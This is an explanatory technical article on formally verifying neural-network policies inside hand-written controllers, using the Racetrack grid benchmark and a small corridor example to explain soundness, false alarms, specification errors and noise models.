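# Proving the safety of systems in which a neural network steers a hand-written controller on a grid

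## The system and what it means to prove it safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every possible situation. Researchers first applied it to hardware and conventional software. Over the past decade they have extended it to neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters set by training. More recently they have begun applying it to systems in which a neural network makes the decisions and an ordinary program carries them out.

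A simple system of this kind moves an agent, such as a vehicle or a robot, across a grid map on which some cells hold obstacles and others are goals. The trained network, called the *policy*, takes the agent's current state and chooses an action, such as "brake" or "turn left". Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in which good moves earn a numerical reward. The *controller* is the hand-written program that calls the policy, moves the agent and checks the result. The proof has to cover the *composite system*, which consists of the policy, the controller and the map. A common test case is Racetrack, a benchmark program in which the agent is a vehicle.

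The controller works in a loop. In each round it does four things:

1. It reads the agent's current state.
2. It calls the policy with that state and receives an action.
3. It applies the action and moves the agent.
4. It checks whether the agent has hit an obstacle or reached a goal.

The loop ends when the vehicle crashes or reaches a goal, or after a fixed number of steps. *Crash avoidance* means that no execution hits an obstacle within the step limit. *Goal reachability* means that every execution reaches a goal within the limit. This is stricter than crash avoidance, which a vehicle could satisfy by never moving.

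### States, executions and safety

A corridor of ten cells can illustrate most of the ideas. The cells are numbered 0 to 9, and a wall stands at 10. In each step, the controller adds the action to the vehicle's speed and then moves the vehicle forward by the new speed. The vehicle starts in cell 6 with speed 2, and the policy brakes by 1 in every step until the vehicle stops.

A *state* is everything that determines what can happen next. In the corridor, it consists of the vehicle's position and speed, so the vehicle starts in state (6, 2). Position alone is not enough, because a vehicle in cell 9 is safe at rest but hits the wall at speed 2, even if it brakes. From (6, 2), one braking step leads to (7, 1) and another to (7, 0), where the vehicle stays.

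An *execution* is a sequence of states that begins in an allowed start state and follows the system's rules from each state to the next. A state is *reachable* if it appears in some execution. The corridor has three reachable states, (6, 2), (7, 1) and (7, 0), and the fatal state (9, 2) is not one of them.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) defines a safety property as a pair of conditions, φ₀ for the start states and φ_U for the unsafe states. A system is safe if no state that satisfies φ_U is reachable from a state that satisfies φ₀. The paper applies this definition to the "policy-restricted" state space, which keeps only the moves that the policy selects. The restriction matters because a vehicle that could crash in the corridor if it were free to take any action cannot crash there under the braking policy.

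Some states have more than one possible successor. If the controller may ignore the brake command, for example, the vehicle at (6, 2) can move to (7, 1) or to (8, 2). This is a *nondeterministic choice*, one with several possible outcomes and no probabilities assigned to them, and a proof has to cover every outcome.

When probabilities are available, the usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. It also has a reward function, which matters for training but doesn't affect whether a crash can happen. In the corridor, braking at (6, 2) might lead to (7, 1) with probability 0.9 and to (8, 2) with probability 0.1. Fixing the policy π removes the choice of action and turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, with transition probabilities P(s, π(s),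 s′). If the policy brakes at (6, 2), those two transitions are the only ones from that state.

### Soundness and false alarms

The corridor has only three reachable states, but a large map with noise can have far too many to list, so many methods use a coarser description. An *over-approximation* is a description that includes all real behaviours and possibly some impossible ones. In the corridor, "the vehicle is in cells 6 to 9 with a speed between 0 and 2" is an over-approximation because it covers the three reachable states and nine others.

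If the larger set of behaviours contains no crash, the real system cannot crash either. Vinzent and colleagues rely on this argument. But a crash in the larger set does not prove that the real system can crash. The nine extra states include (9, 2), where braking comes too late, so an analysis based on this description reports a possible crash. This is a *false alarm*, a violation that exists only in the over-approximation.

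False alarms can also arise when an analysis groups states together and loses track of which action the policy takes in each. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) had to handle this source of error separately. Suppose an analysis treats (7, 1) and (7, 0) as one group. The policy brakes in (7, 1) and does nothing in (7, 0), so both actions look possible in both states. The analysis then has to include the case where the vehicle does nothing in (7, 1) and rolls on to cell 8, although the real policy always brakes there.

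An analysis is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It may still raise false alarms by failing to prove that a safe system is safe. If vehicles may start in cell 9 at speed 2, an analysis that covers only vehicles starting at rest is unsound, because it could declare the corridor safe when a vehicle starting at speed 2 makes it unsafe.

### Why the two parts need a joint analysis

Good tools exist for proving things about programs and about networks, but applying them separately to each part isn't enough to prove the whole system safe. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*.

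The controller's code calls the network, but a tool for ordinary programs has no information about the result, so to stay sound it must assume that the network could return any action. In the corridor, this includes returning 0 twice in a row, which carries the vehicle from cell 6 to cell 8 and then into the wall at 10. This is a false alarm because the braking policy never outputs 0 at speed 2, but the tool cannot rule it out from the controller's code. On Racetrack, Christakis and colleagues could not prove crash avoidance even with their most precise analysis of the controller alone.

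An analysis of the network alone leaves out the map and the controller, which determine where the walls are and how the vehicle moves. It therefore has to allow any input, including states such as (9, 2) that the vehicle never enters, and it cannot define a crash. Such an analysis might prove that the policy brakes whenever the speed is positive, but it could not prove that the vehicle stops in time.

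The controller's state limits the inputs the network can receive, and the network's output limits the states the controller can enter next. Analysing either part alone misses the limits set by the other. In the corridor, the only input at the start is (6, 2), for which the network returns −1. The only possible next state is therefore (7, 1), where the network returns −1 again. That leads to (7, 0), where the output is 0 and the state repeats, so no new states can appear and the proof is complete.

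This does not force a single tool to process everything at once. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the work. Their proofs use an *inductive invariant*, a statement that holds at the start, survives every step and implies safety. For the corridor, with position p and speed v, one such statement is

p + v(v − 1)/2 = 7.

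The left side of the equation is the cell where the vehicle stops if it keeps braking. It equals 7 at (6, 2) and does not change after a braking step. A vehicle that satisfies the equation cannot be beyond cell 7.

The hard part is checking that every step preserves the invariant, since a step involves both the network and the movement. When Zhou and Tripakis put both into one formula, the solver ran past its one-hour limit on every network larger than 2 × 56 neurons. They therefore split the check in two with an intermediate statement, a "bridge". A network verifier proves that the network satisfies the bridge, and a general-purpose constraint solver proves that the bridge and the rules of movement together preserve the invariant. Checking networks of up to 2 × 1024 neurons this way took seconds.

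The bridge must relate the network's outputs to its inputs. "The output is −1 or 0" is true of the braking policy but too weak, because it permits the output 0 at speed 2. "The output is −1 when the speed is positive and 0 otherwise" is sufficient. Zhou and Tripakis show the same failure with a counter that should cycle from 0 to 3. If the bridge lists the network's possible outputs without the inputs that trigger them, it permits the counter to reach 4.

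A related method, VerSAILLE, starts from the control side. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, engineers first prove that a whole range of control actions is safe, then use that proof to derive a requirement on the network. The safety guarantee holds for any network that meets the requirement, with no time limit. Both methods can use separate tools for the proof, but only after someone has found a statement that accounts for the network and its surroundings together.

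### One decision or a whole execution

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls to the network, as in image classification. For policies that act repeatedly, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification.

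*Step-wise* verification checks whether the policy can select an unsafe action in a single decision. Given the network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, the policy fails exactly when f(x) is in Y for some x in X. In the survey's example, a robot with distance sensors can go forward, left or right. X contains the sensor readings close to one in which an obstacle is straight ahead, and the policy fails if it selects "forward" for any of them. The check needs no model of how the robot moves, so existing network verifiers can perform it directly, and the tools for it are the most mature.

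*Multi-step* verification checks whether any execution can reach an unsafe state. For a set X₀ of start states, sₜ must not be a crash state for any s₀ in X₀ and any time t. Checking this requires a model of the environment and much more computation. Control engineers make nearly the same distinction between open-loop verification, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines as certifying the network in isolation, and closed-loop verification, which includes the system that the network steers.

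A policy can pass the step-wise check and still crash. Suppose a different policy keeps its speed in cells 0 to 8 and brakes in cell 9. It always brakes next to the wall, so it passes a check of that one decision. But if the vehicle starts in cell 7 with speed 2, it moves to cell 9, brakes as required, and hits the wall with speed 1. The decision in cell 7 caused the crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes the same difficulty in repairing a policy, since the decision that has to change may lie several steps before the violation.

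A policy can also fail the step-wise check and still be safe. For example, a policy that accelerates at (9, 0) fails the check, but this does no harm if no execution ever reaches cell 9.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) collected 780 policies that steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. They checked whether each policy would ever drive forward into an obstacle when it could have turned away, and 752 failed these one-step checks. They also looked for loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either by alternating left and right or by repeating the same 30-degree turn twelve times to complete a circle. A robot in such a loop does not crash, but it never reaches its goal. Of the 28 policies that passed the collision checks, 26 failed these multi-step checks,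 so only two passed everything.

These counts are not crash rates, because without a map the verifier may consider almost any combination of sensor readings, including readings that cause failures but might never occur in a particular building. Amir and colleagues did, however, reproduce collisions and loops on a physical robot.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had studied an early neural-network version of it for years, mostly by checking properties of single decisions, such as that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to commands and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even so, they usually found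 a near collision in under a minute, and the near collision also occurred when they replayed it on the original networks. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

### What testing leaves open

A proof is needed when a system has too many possible executions to test them all. In the corridor without noise, a single run is enough to show whether the system is safe, because there is one start state and one possible execution. But if each of 50 steps has two possible outcomes, there are 2⁵⁰ possible executions, or about a million billion.

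Random tests can miss nearly all unsafe runs. Bak and Tran simulated the aircraft system after they knew it was unsafe, running 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. When the two aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 unsafe runs on average. When their relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million. At least 93 of those 100 batches therefore contained none, and a tester who ran only one batch would probably have found no unsafe runs. In the seven unsafe runs, the own aircraft flew at no more than 343 feet per second, while the closed-loop analysis had found a collision at 964 feet per second.

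Tests that search for failures do better, but they still miss some. Amir and colleagues compared their verifier with gradient-based attacks, which adjust an input in small steps toward a violation. The attacks found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126. When an attack finds no violation, one may still exist.

### The order of the work

To prove such a system safe, one first writes down the program, the allowed start states and the property. The next step is to decide whether to treat the noise as a nondeterministic choice or to give it known probabilities. The choice of method comes after this, because methods differ in the kinds of noise and the sizes of map and network they can handle. The verdict needs careful interpretation, since an alarm may be false and a proof holds only for the system as written down. If the proof fails, one changes the policy, the controller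 or the allowed start states and runs the analysis again.

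## Writing down the program, the start states and the property

A safety proof applies to a written specification, which consists of a program (or a model of one), a set of start states and a property. If the specification differs from the system people run, that system can crash even though the proof is correct. A verification tool cannot detect the difference because the specification is its only input. Racetrack is small enough to specify in full, but its specification can still contain mistakes.

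### The rules of Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pencil-and-paper game. People were playing it by the 1960s, and Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973. Players draw a track on squared paper and take turns moving their cars between grid points. On each turn, a player can repeat the car's previous move or shift its end point by one square in any direction. Cars therefore have inertia, so players have to slow down well before a bend.

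AI researchers later turned the Racetrack game into a planning benchmark with a single vehicle. In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Barto, Bradtke and Singh for this version. They call it a toy example, since the vehicle is alone on the road and the policy has complete information about the map. They value it for research because traffic, fuel use or a limited field of view can be added one at a time.

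Gros, Hermanns and colleagues give exact rules in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model appearing in "Deep Statistical Model Checking"*. The vehicle's position is a cell (x, y), and its velocity (dx, dy) is the number of cells it moves in each direction per step. These four whole numbers make up its state. In each step the policy picks one of nine accelerations (ax, ay), where each component is −1, 0 or 1. The new velocity and position are

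d′x = dx + ax, d′y = dy + ay,

x′ = x + d′x, y′ = y + d′y.

For example, a vehicle at (4, 2) with velocity (2, 1) that accelerates by (−1, 1) gets velocity (1, 2) and moves to (5, 4). The corridor follows the same rules in one dimension. Since speed changes by at most 1 per step, a vehicle at speed 5 that brakes immediately still covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before stopping.

A fast vehicle passes over several cells in one step, so checking only the cell where it lands would let it jump over walls. Gros and colleagues therefore check a series of cells along the way. If the vehicle moves straight along a row or column, these are all the cells on the line. Otherwise, the researchers divide the line into n equal parts, where n is the larger of |dx| and |dy|, and round each dividing point to the nearest cell. The vehicle has crashed if it has left the grid or if any of these cells is a wall.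 They test for goal cells in the same way.

The original version of this rule wrongly used n = dx, which gives too few points when the vehicle moves mostly in the y direction. If a vehicle moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the rule with n = 3 checks the cells (0, 1) and (1, 2) in between, but with n = 1 it checks only the two end points, so the vehicle could drive through a wall on either of those cells. A proof based on the original rule could therefore contain no logical errors and still wrongly conclude that this move is safe.

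Even the corrected rule is a convention. The straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) clips a corner of cell (0, 1), but the rule checks (1, 1) and (1, 2) instead. Whoever writes the specification decides whether clipping a corner counts as a crash.

### The program, line by line

Christakis and colleagues wrote Racetrack as a C program. Without the details, it works as follows:

```
 1  state ← any cell of the map
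 2  assume state is neither an obstacle nor a goal
 3  result ← stuck
 4  steps ← 0
 5  while steps < 50 and result = stuck
 6      choose freely between
 7          acceleration ← 0
 8      and
 9          acceleration ← policy(state)
10      state ← move(state, acceleration)
11      if the vehicle has crashed, result ← crash
12      otherwise, if it has reached a goal, result ← goal
13      steps ← steps + 1
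14  assert result = goal
```

Line 1 chooses the start cell nondeterministically, so a proof has to cover every cell that line 2 allows. An *assume* statement makes the verifier ignore every execution in which the condition is false. Here it excludes starts on obstacles and goals. Assumptions need particular care because the proof doesn't cover anything they exclude.

Line 3 sets the result to "stuck", which means the vehicle has neither crashed nor reached a goal. The loop on line 5 repeats until the result changes or the vehicle has taken 50 steps.

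Lines 6 to 9 contain the environment noise, where the controller either calls the policy or sets the acceleration to zero, which keeps the velocity unchanged. The noise is optional, and without it line 9 runs in every step. Line 10 moves the vehicle, and lines 11 and 12 record a crash or arrival at the goal.

Line 14 states the property as an *assert* statement, a claim that the verifier must prove for every execution. The result can only be "stuck", "crash" or "goal", so proving that it is always "goal" shows both that the system never crashes and that it reaches the goal. To show only that the system never crashes, it is enough to prove that the result is never "crash".

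In the corridor without noise, the vehicle stops in cell 7. The corridor has no goal, so the loop runs for all 50 steps, the result remains "stuck" and the assertion fails, although the vehicle never crashes. If cell 7 were a goal, the loop would end after one step and the assertion would hold.

The property must be written separately from the training reward because the two can differ. In a course assignment from Montana State University, for example, the aim is to reach the finish line as quickly as possible. A policy can do well by that measure and still crash from a few start cells, but the assertion fails if even one execution ends in a crash.

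### What the step limit does

Computer scientists distinguish between *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, and *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite execution can violate a safety property. For example, if the vehicle crashes at step 12, it has violated crash avoidance. To refute a liveness property such as "the vehicle eventually reaches a goal", one has to show that the vehicle can go on forever without arriving, because after any finite execution it might still arrive later.

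The step limit avoids this problem, because "the vehicle reaches a goal within 50 steps" is false once the vehicle has taken 50 steps without reaching one. Christakis and colleagues therefore treat both of their properties as safety properties, and a single assertion at the end of the program can express them.

If goal reachability holds, every execution ends at a goal within the step limit, so nothing remains to prove about later steps. Crash avoidance alone does not rule out a vehicle that is still moving hitting a wall at step 51. Removing the limit requires an argument that holds for any number of steps, such as an inductive invariant. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) takes this approach to prove that a modelled car on a single highway lane never collides with another, however long the trip.

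A limit can also be too short. If the policy moves the vehicle one cell per step, the vehicle covers only 50 cells in 50 steps, so on a large map it may still be on its way to the goal when the loop ends. The assertion then fails even though the vehicle would have arrived safely.

### What the colours mean

Christakis and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each start cell and coloured the map according to the results.

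| Colour | What the analysis proved for this start cell | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The vehicle always reaches a goal within 50 steps and never crashes on the way | Nothing within the specification |
| Blue | The vehicle never crashes within 50 steps | Whether it always reaches a goal in time |
| Red | Neither property | Whether it can crash, and whether it always reaches a goal |

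A red cell does not prove that a crash is possible, because the analysis may have raised a false alarm.

A red cell can lie among green ones because each colour belongs to a start state, which includes a velocity. A vehicle that starts on a neighbouring green cell may never enter the red cell, or it may enter at a lower speed or in a different direction than a vehicle that starts there.

For example, the corridor illustrates this if every vehicle starts at speed 2 and the policy's only defect is that it accelerates instead of braking in state (4, 2). A vehicle that starts in cell 4 then moves to (7, 3), brakes to (9, 2), and hits the wall at 10 in the next step. A vehicle that starts in cell 3 brakes and enters cell 4 at speed 1, where the policy behaves normally and stops it. A vehicle that starts in cell 5 never enters cell 4. An analysis would mark cell 4 red but prove that vehicles starting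 in cells 3 and 5 do not crash.

For the same reason, a vehicle may crash after entering a green cell on the map if it arrives faster than the starting speed the analysis used for that cell.

### The size of the benchmark

The real program has about 400 lines of C. Much of the extra length comes from steps that take one line each in the outline above. The move function, for example, traces the vehicle's path and checks it for obstacles.

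The policy is a fully connected network with four layers, so each neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. It has 14 inputs, 64 neurons in each hidden layer and 9 outputs, one for each acceleration. Only four of the inputs are needed to define the state. The others include distances to goals and obstacles, which the controller can calculate from the state and the map, so they do not add new states.

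Christakis and colleagues used three maps from earlier research: barto-small (12 × 35, or 420 cells), barto-big (30 × 33, or 990 cells) and ring (45 × 50, or 2,250 cells). These counts include obstacles. Each map has its own trained network. The team produced 26 versions of the benchmark by varying the map, the amount of training, the noise and some features of the controller.

The controller stores positions, velocities and distances as integers, while the network calculates with floating-point numbers, which are rounded decimals. An interface layer converts the controller's integers to scaled floating-point inputs and the network's outputs to one of the nine accelerations. The researchers chose integers because the tool that analyses their controller has difficulty with floating-point numbers, as most such tools do.

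### Verifying the code or a model of it

A verifier can work on the controller's code or on a separate model of the system. The tool built by Christakis and colleagues works on the code, which it reads as LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form that a compiler produces from C. The proof therefore covers details that a model might omit, such as how the program looks up cells in its map arrays. It also covers any special behaviour of the controller. In some versions of the benchmark, for instance, the controller simulates the next few steps and reverses the policy's acceleration if the simulation shows a crash, so a model without this feature would describe a different system.

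A proof about the code still relies on the rest of the compiler, the hardware and the way the network runs. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeuroCodeBench* that tools for verifying neural networks cannot rule out software faults in a network's implementation. Some of these tools also ignore rounding and treat the network's arithmetic as infinitely precise. If the scores for "brake" and "keep speed" are almost equal, a rounding error could change which is higher, and the program would then take an action that the proof did not consider.

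One remedy is to translate the network into C and verify it like any other code. Manino and colleagues collected 32 networks in plain C with 607 safety properties and found that leading software verifiers struggled to give correct verdicts. They attribute this to the size of the larger networks and the tools' incomplete support for C's mathematical functions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which introduces a larger version of the benchmark, reports that tools that check a network's code at the level of individual bits still handle much smaller problems than network verifiers that assume infinite precision.

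Racetrack also makes code verification look more complete than it would be for a physical vehicle. The proof covers the vehicle's motion only because the program includes the move function. On a real road, physics determines the motion and engineers have to model it, so any proof about a physical vehicle depends partly on a model.

The best-known Racetrack model is written in JANI, a language for models with probabilities. Most leading *model checkers*, which are tools that examine the possible behaviours of a model, support JANI. Gros and colleagues divide their model into two automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of situations. The vehicle automaton stores the position and velocity in four integer variables and has nine transitions, one for each acceleration. After each move, it sends the start and end points to the collision automaton, which returns "valid",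 "crash" or "goal". The map is a constant array, so only the array has to change to use another map.

The JANI model includes the map, the motion, the collision rule and the probability that an acceleration fails to take effect, but not the policy or the controller's code. In deep statistical model checking, one method based on the model, the tool runs the network to choose an action whenever the model allows more than one. Mazouni and colleagues note that the network can remain a black box, but the method needs an executable formal model. The user then has to trust that the real controller behaves like this model.

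For a safety proof, the model must over-approximate the code's behaviour. It must include every step the code can take, but it may also include steps the code cannot take. If it leaves out one of the code's steps, a proof about the model may not hold for the code.

Small differences in the rules can change a verdict. In the JANI model, the collision automaton first checks whether a move ends inside the grid. On the barto-big map, the goals are in the last column, so a vehicle that crosses them and lands beyond the edge has crashed. In the textbook exercise that the blog post *sandb exercise racetrack* (2022) covers, the run ends when the car crosses the finish line, so the same move would succeed. If a move passes a goal and then a wall, the collision automaton reports the goal because it comes first on the path, but a program that tests for crashes before goals, as in the outline above,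 could report a crash.

Engineers can look for such differences by running the same case in both versions. If the model crashes, they replay the same start state and actions in the code. They can also record steps from the code and check each one against the model. Prebet and colleagues illustrate how to derive such a check with a simplified car that must stay at a positive position p. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. A new velocity is safe if

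p + Tv > 0,

because the car then cannot reach zero before the controller runs again. The check also requires that the controller leaves the position unchanged and resets the clock. A recorded step that fails the check lies outside the model, so the proof does not cover it. But passing the check on many recorded steps does not show that the code will always follow the model.

Their highway study found a mismatch of this kind. The researchers built their model from a written specification, but the neural networks had learned to drive in an accompanying simulator that was inconsistent with the specification in several ways. After trying to correct the inconsistencies, they still found many cases where the networks chose unsafe actions, which they took as a sign of problems in the simulator. A policy can learn to be safe in the simulator but be unsafe under the specification, even when neither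 contains an obvious programming error.

### A checklist of specification errors

The following errors can lead to a misleading verdict even when the verification tool works correctly:

- The start set leaves out moving vehicles. Textbook versions of Racetrack often start at rest, but if the policy can take over a vehicle that is already moving, the start set must include the speeds at which this happens.
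- The assumptions contradict each other. If one requires a speed above 3 and another a speed of at most 2, no executions remain and every assertion holds. To test for this, replace the assertion with a claim that is always false. If the tool still reports a proof, it has no executions to check.
- The collision test skips cells. Placing a wall in the middle of a fast move, once for each direction, will reveal this.
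- The property is too weak. A useful specification usually requires progress as well as crash avoidance.
- The meaning of "reaching a goal" is unclear. The script that generates the first JANI models has a setting for whether the car must park on the goal line, according to Perspicuous Computing's *Racetrack Variants*, a page from a German research project. The specification should also cover a move that touches both a goal and a wall.
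- The step limit is too short. If raising it turns a blue cell green, the vehicle only needed more time. If the cell turns red, the shorter limit may have hidden a crash.
- The interface layer does not match the training setup. The network must receive its 14 inputs in the same order and on the same scale as in training, and each output must stand for the same acceleration.
- The proof concerns a different network. Retraining changes the policy, so engineers have to repeat the proof for the new version.
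- The noise differs from the disturbances that occur in operation. If the specification leaves out a disturbance, the proof may not apply to the real system. If it includes one that cannot occur, the proof may fail for a system that is safe.

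## Deciding what the noise means

In the Racetrack program, the controller may ignore the policy and leave the vehicle's velocity unchanged. The specification has to state where this can happen and whether it happens with a known probability. Both decisions affect the verdict, so the same policy on the same map can be safe under one definition of noise and crash under another.

Christakis and colleagues define two kinds of noise. *Environment noise* can cancel an action after the policy has chosen it. *Network noise* widens the range of actions that can be chosen, so the vehicle may take an action other than the one the policy ranks highest. Each of their noisy experiments uses one kind or the other.

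### Environment noise

The controller switches environment noise off near obstacles, where a failed action could make a crash unavoidable. A parameter called *od*, for obstacle distance, sets how far this applies, so there is no noise in any state at most od cells from an obstacle. A smaller od means noise in more states. With od = 1, for example, the policy has full control only in the cells next to an obstacle.

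Christakis and colleagues tested od = 1, 2 and 3. They left out od = 0, which allows noise in every free cell, because they expected that no start cell could be proved safe. Once a vehicle is moving, such noise can block every later change of velocity, so that the vehicle travels in a straight line until it hits something or happens to cross a goal.

The corridor shows how much the limit matters. The vehicle again starts in cell 6 with speed 2, four cells from the wall.

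- **Noise everywhere:** The vehicle can crash. If braking fails in the first two steps, it moves from cell 6 to cell 8 and then into the wall.
- **od = 3:** Noise can occur only in cells 0 to 6. If the first braking action fails, the vehicle reaches (8, 2), but from there braking always works. It moves to (9, 1) and stops in cell 9, so the corridor is safe.
- **od = 2:** Noise can now occur in cell 7 as well. A vehicle at (7, 1) may roll on to (8, 1), where it brakes and stops. The corridor is still safe.
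- **od = 1:** Noise can also occur in cell 8. A vehicle at (8, 2) may keep its speed and hit the wall, so the corridor is unsafe.

Every execution that is possible with od = 3 is also possible with od = 1, because lowering od only adds outcomes. A proof for od = 1 therefore also covers od = 2 and od = 3, but a proof for od = 3 does not cover the noisier settings.

The limit is a distance, but the room a vehicle needs for braking also depends on its speed, so a value of od that protects slow vehicles may be too small for fast ones. Suppose the vehicle starts in cell 6 with speed 3. Without noise, it passes through (8, 2) and (9, 1) and stops in time. With od = 3, the first braking action may fail, which takes the vehicle to (9, 3), and it then hits the wall even though it brakes.

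### Network noise

The policy's network gives the nine accelerations confidence values that add up to 1. Normally the vehicle takes the acceleration with the highest value, even if that value is low. With network noise, it may take any acceleration whose value exceeds a threshold ε. A lower threshold would mean more noise. Christakis and colleagues use ε = 0.25.

If the confidence values are known exactly, at most three accelerations can qualify, because four values above 0.25 would add up to more than 1. There may also be none that qualify, because the highest of nine values can be as low as 1/9, or about 0.11. The published rule does not cover this case, but a specification can do so by always allowing the top-rated acceleration.

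The analysis, however, considers a whole set of states at once. For each acceleration, it computes an interval that contains the acceleration's confidence value for every state in the set. An acceleration qualifies if the upper end of its interval exceeds ε. The upper ends can add up to more than 1, so four or more accelerations may qualify, and in principle all nine.

For example, suppose the corridor policy at (6, 2) has a confidence of 0.7 in braking, 0.2 in keeping its speed and 0.1 in accelerating. Only braking exceeds 0.25. But a coarse analyser might prove only that the confidence in keeping speed is at most 0.3, so it cannot exclude the vehicle keeping its speed and moving to (8, 2). An analyser that lowers this bound to 0.22 can rule the move out.

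The amount of network noise therefore depends partly on the analyser's precision. Two analysers with the same ε may in effect be checking different systems, one noisier than the other. This makes them harder to compare, because the more precise analyser also has the easier task.

The analysis remains sound because the upper end of an interval is never below the true confidence. The analysis therefore includes every acceleration that would qualify with exact values, so a proof also covers a vehicle that uses those values. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the policy may be undecided between a safe and a dangerous action, or the intervals may be too wide.

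Unlike environment noise, network noise affects only states in which the policy is undecided, or appears undecided to the analyser, and it does not stop near obstacles. It can also make the vehicle accelerate towards a wall if the policy gives that action enough confidence, whereas environment noise can only leave the velocity unchanged.

Christakis and colleagues liken network noise to the random action selection common in reinforcement learning, where a policy picks each action with a certain probability. The threshold captures only part of this behaviour. Suppose one acceleration has a confidence of 0.28 and the other eight have 0.09 each. A proof with ε = 0.25 would cover only the first, so it would not apply to a policy that chose actions in proportion to their confidence, which would pick one of the other eight 72% of the time.

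### How realistic the noise is

Christakis and colleagues say they added environment noise to make verification harder and did not intend it to be realistic. They still call it "not entirely unrealistic", since its effect resembles a vehicle correcting its course near an obstacle. They add that noise is common in reinforcement learning, where it can represent imperfections such as slippery ground.

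The idea of cancelling accelerations comes from an earlier probabilistic model of Racetrack, which Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) describe in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. In that model, an acceleration has no effect with a fixed probability, 20% in most of their experiments, and the vehicle keeps its velocity. The probability is the same close to a wall as anywhere else.

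The limit near obstacles is the least realistic feature of environment noise. A slippery road stays slippery next to a wall, where a failed braking action does the most harm. A green cell on a map with od = 3 depends on the assumption that every action works within three cells of an obstacle. In the corridor, the vehicle is safe with od = 3 but can crash under the noise that Gros and colleagues use. The two groups' results for the same map are therefore not directly comparable.

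The limit makes sense for a benchmark, because if no start cell could be proved safe, the map would be red however good the analysis was, and researchers would learn nothing from it. Anyone relying on such a proof for a physical vehicle would need a reason to believe that actions cannot fail near obstacles, such as a separate emergency brake.

### Worst case or frequency

Two specifications can allow noise in the same states but require different analyses. If noise is a nondeterministic choice, the analysis checks whether any combination of outcomes leads to a crash, whereas if each outcome has a probability, it calculates how often a crash happens. Christakis and colleagues treat noise as nondeterministic. They mention that the controller would cancel an acceleration only with a small probability in practice, but their analysis does not use that probability.

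The corridor is small enough that we can answer both questions by hand. Suppose noise can occur everywhere and each braking action fails with probability q, independently of the others.

1. The first braking action fails with probability q, and the vehicle reaches (8, 2). It crashes if the next one fails too, or if that one works but the one after it, at (9, 1), fails. The probability of a crash from (8, 2) is q + (1 − q)q = 2q − q².
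2. The first braking action works with probability 1 − q, and the vehicle reaches (7, 1). It then crashes only if braking fails three times in a row, which has probability q³.

The total probability of a crash is

q(2q − q²) + (1 − q)q³ = 2q² − q⁴.

With od = 1, the only remaining way to crash is for braking to fail in both of the first two steps, which has probability q². The table gives the results for q = 0.2.

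| Noise | Reachable states before any crash | Can the vehicle crash? | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | 0 |
| od = 3 | 6 | No | 0 |
| od = 2 | 8 | No | 0 |
| od = 1 | 8 | Yes, from (8, 2) | 4% |
| Everywhere | 8 | Yes, from (8, 2) or (9, 1) | 7.8% |

The answers to the yes-or-no question stay the same for any q strictly between 0 and 1, but the probabilities change a great deal. With noise everywhere, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.01 reduces the probability of a crash from 7.8% to 0.02%. A worst-case analysis cannot show this difference, because it gives the same result for a vehicle that crashes in one run in a million as for one that crashes in half its runs.

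A worst-case proof holds for every value of q, the probability that an action fails, even if failures are not independent. On a patch of ice, for example, one failed braking action makes the next failure more likely. If failures were independent and q = 0.2, the probability of five in a row would be 0.03%. On ice, five in a row may be almost certain, so a calculation that assumes independence could greatly underestimate the danger.

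A result about probabilities holds only for the noise level it assumes. Perspicuous Computing describes a version of Racetrack with ice, tarmac and sand, each with its own level of noise. Baier and colleagues evaluated a network trained for one noise level both at that level and on a much more slippery road. For each condition, they mapped the chance of reaching the goal safely from each cell.

The worst case is especially severe for goal reachability. Suppose a vehicle starts at rest, more than od cells from every obstacle. Environment noise can cancel its acceleration in all 50 steps, so it may never move, and goal reachability fails from this start state however good the policy is. If accelerations failed independently with a probability of 20%, the chance of this happening would be about 10⁻³⁵, but a worst-case proof must still cover it.

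One way to avoid such verdicts is to limit the noise, for example to at most five failures in a row. The proof then depends on that limit. The state must also include the number of recent failures, because this number determines whether another failure can follow.

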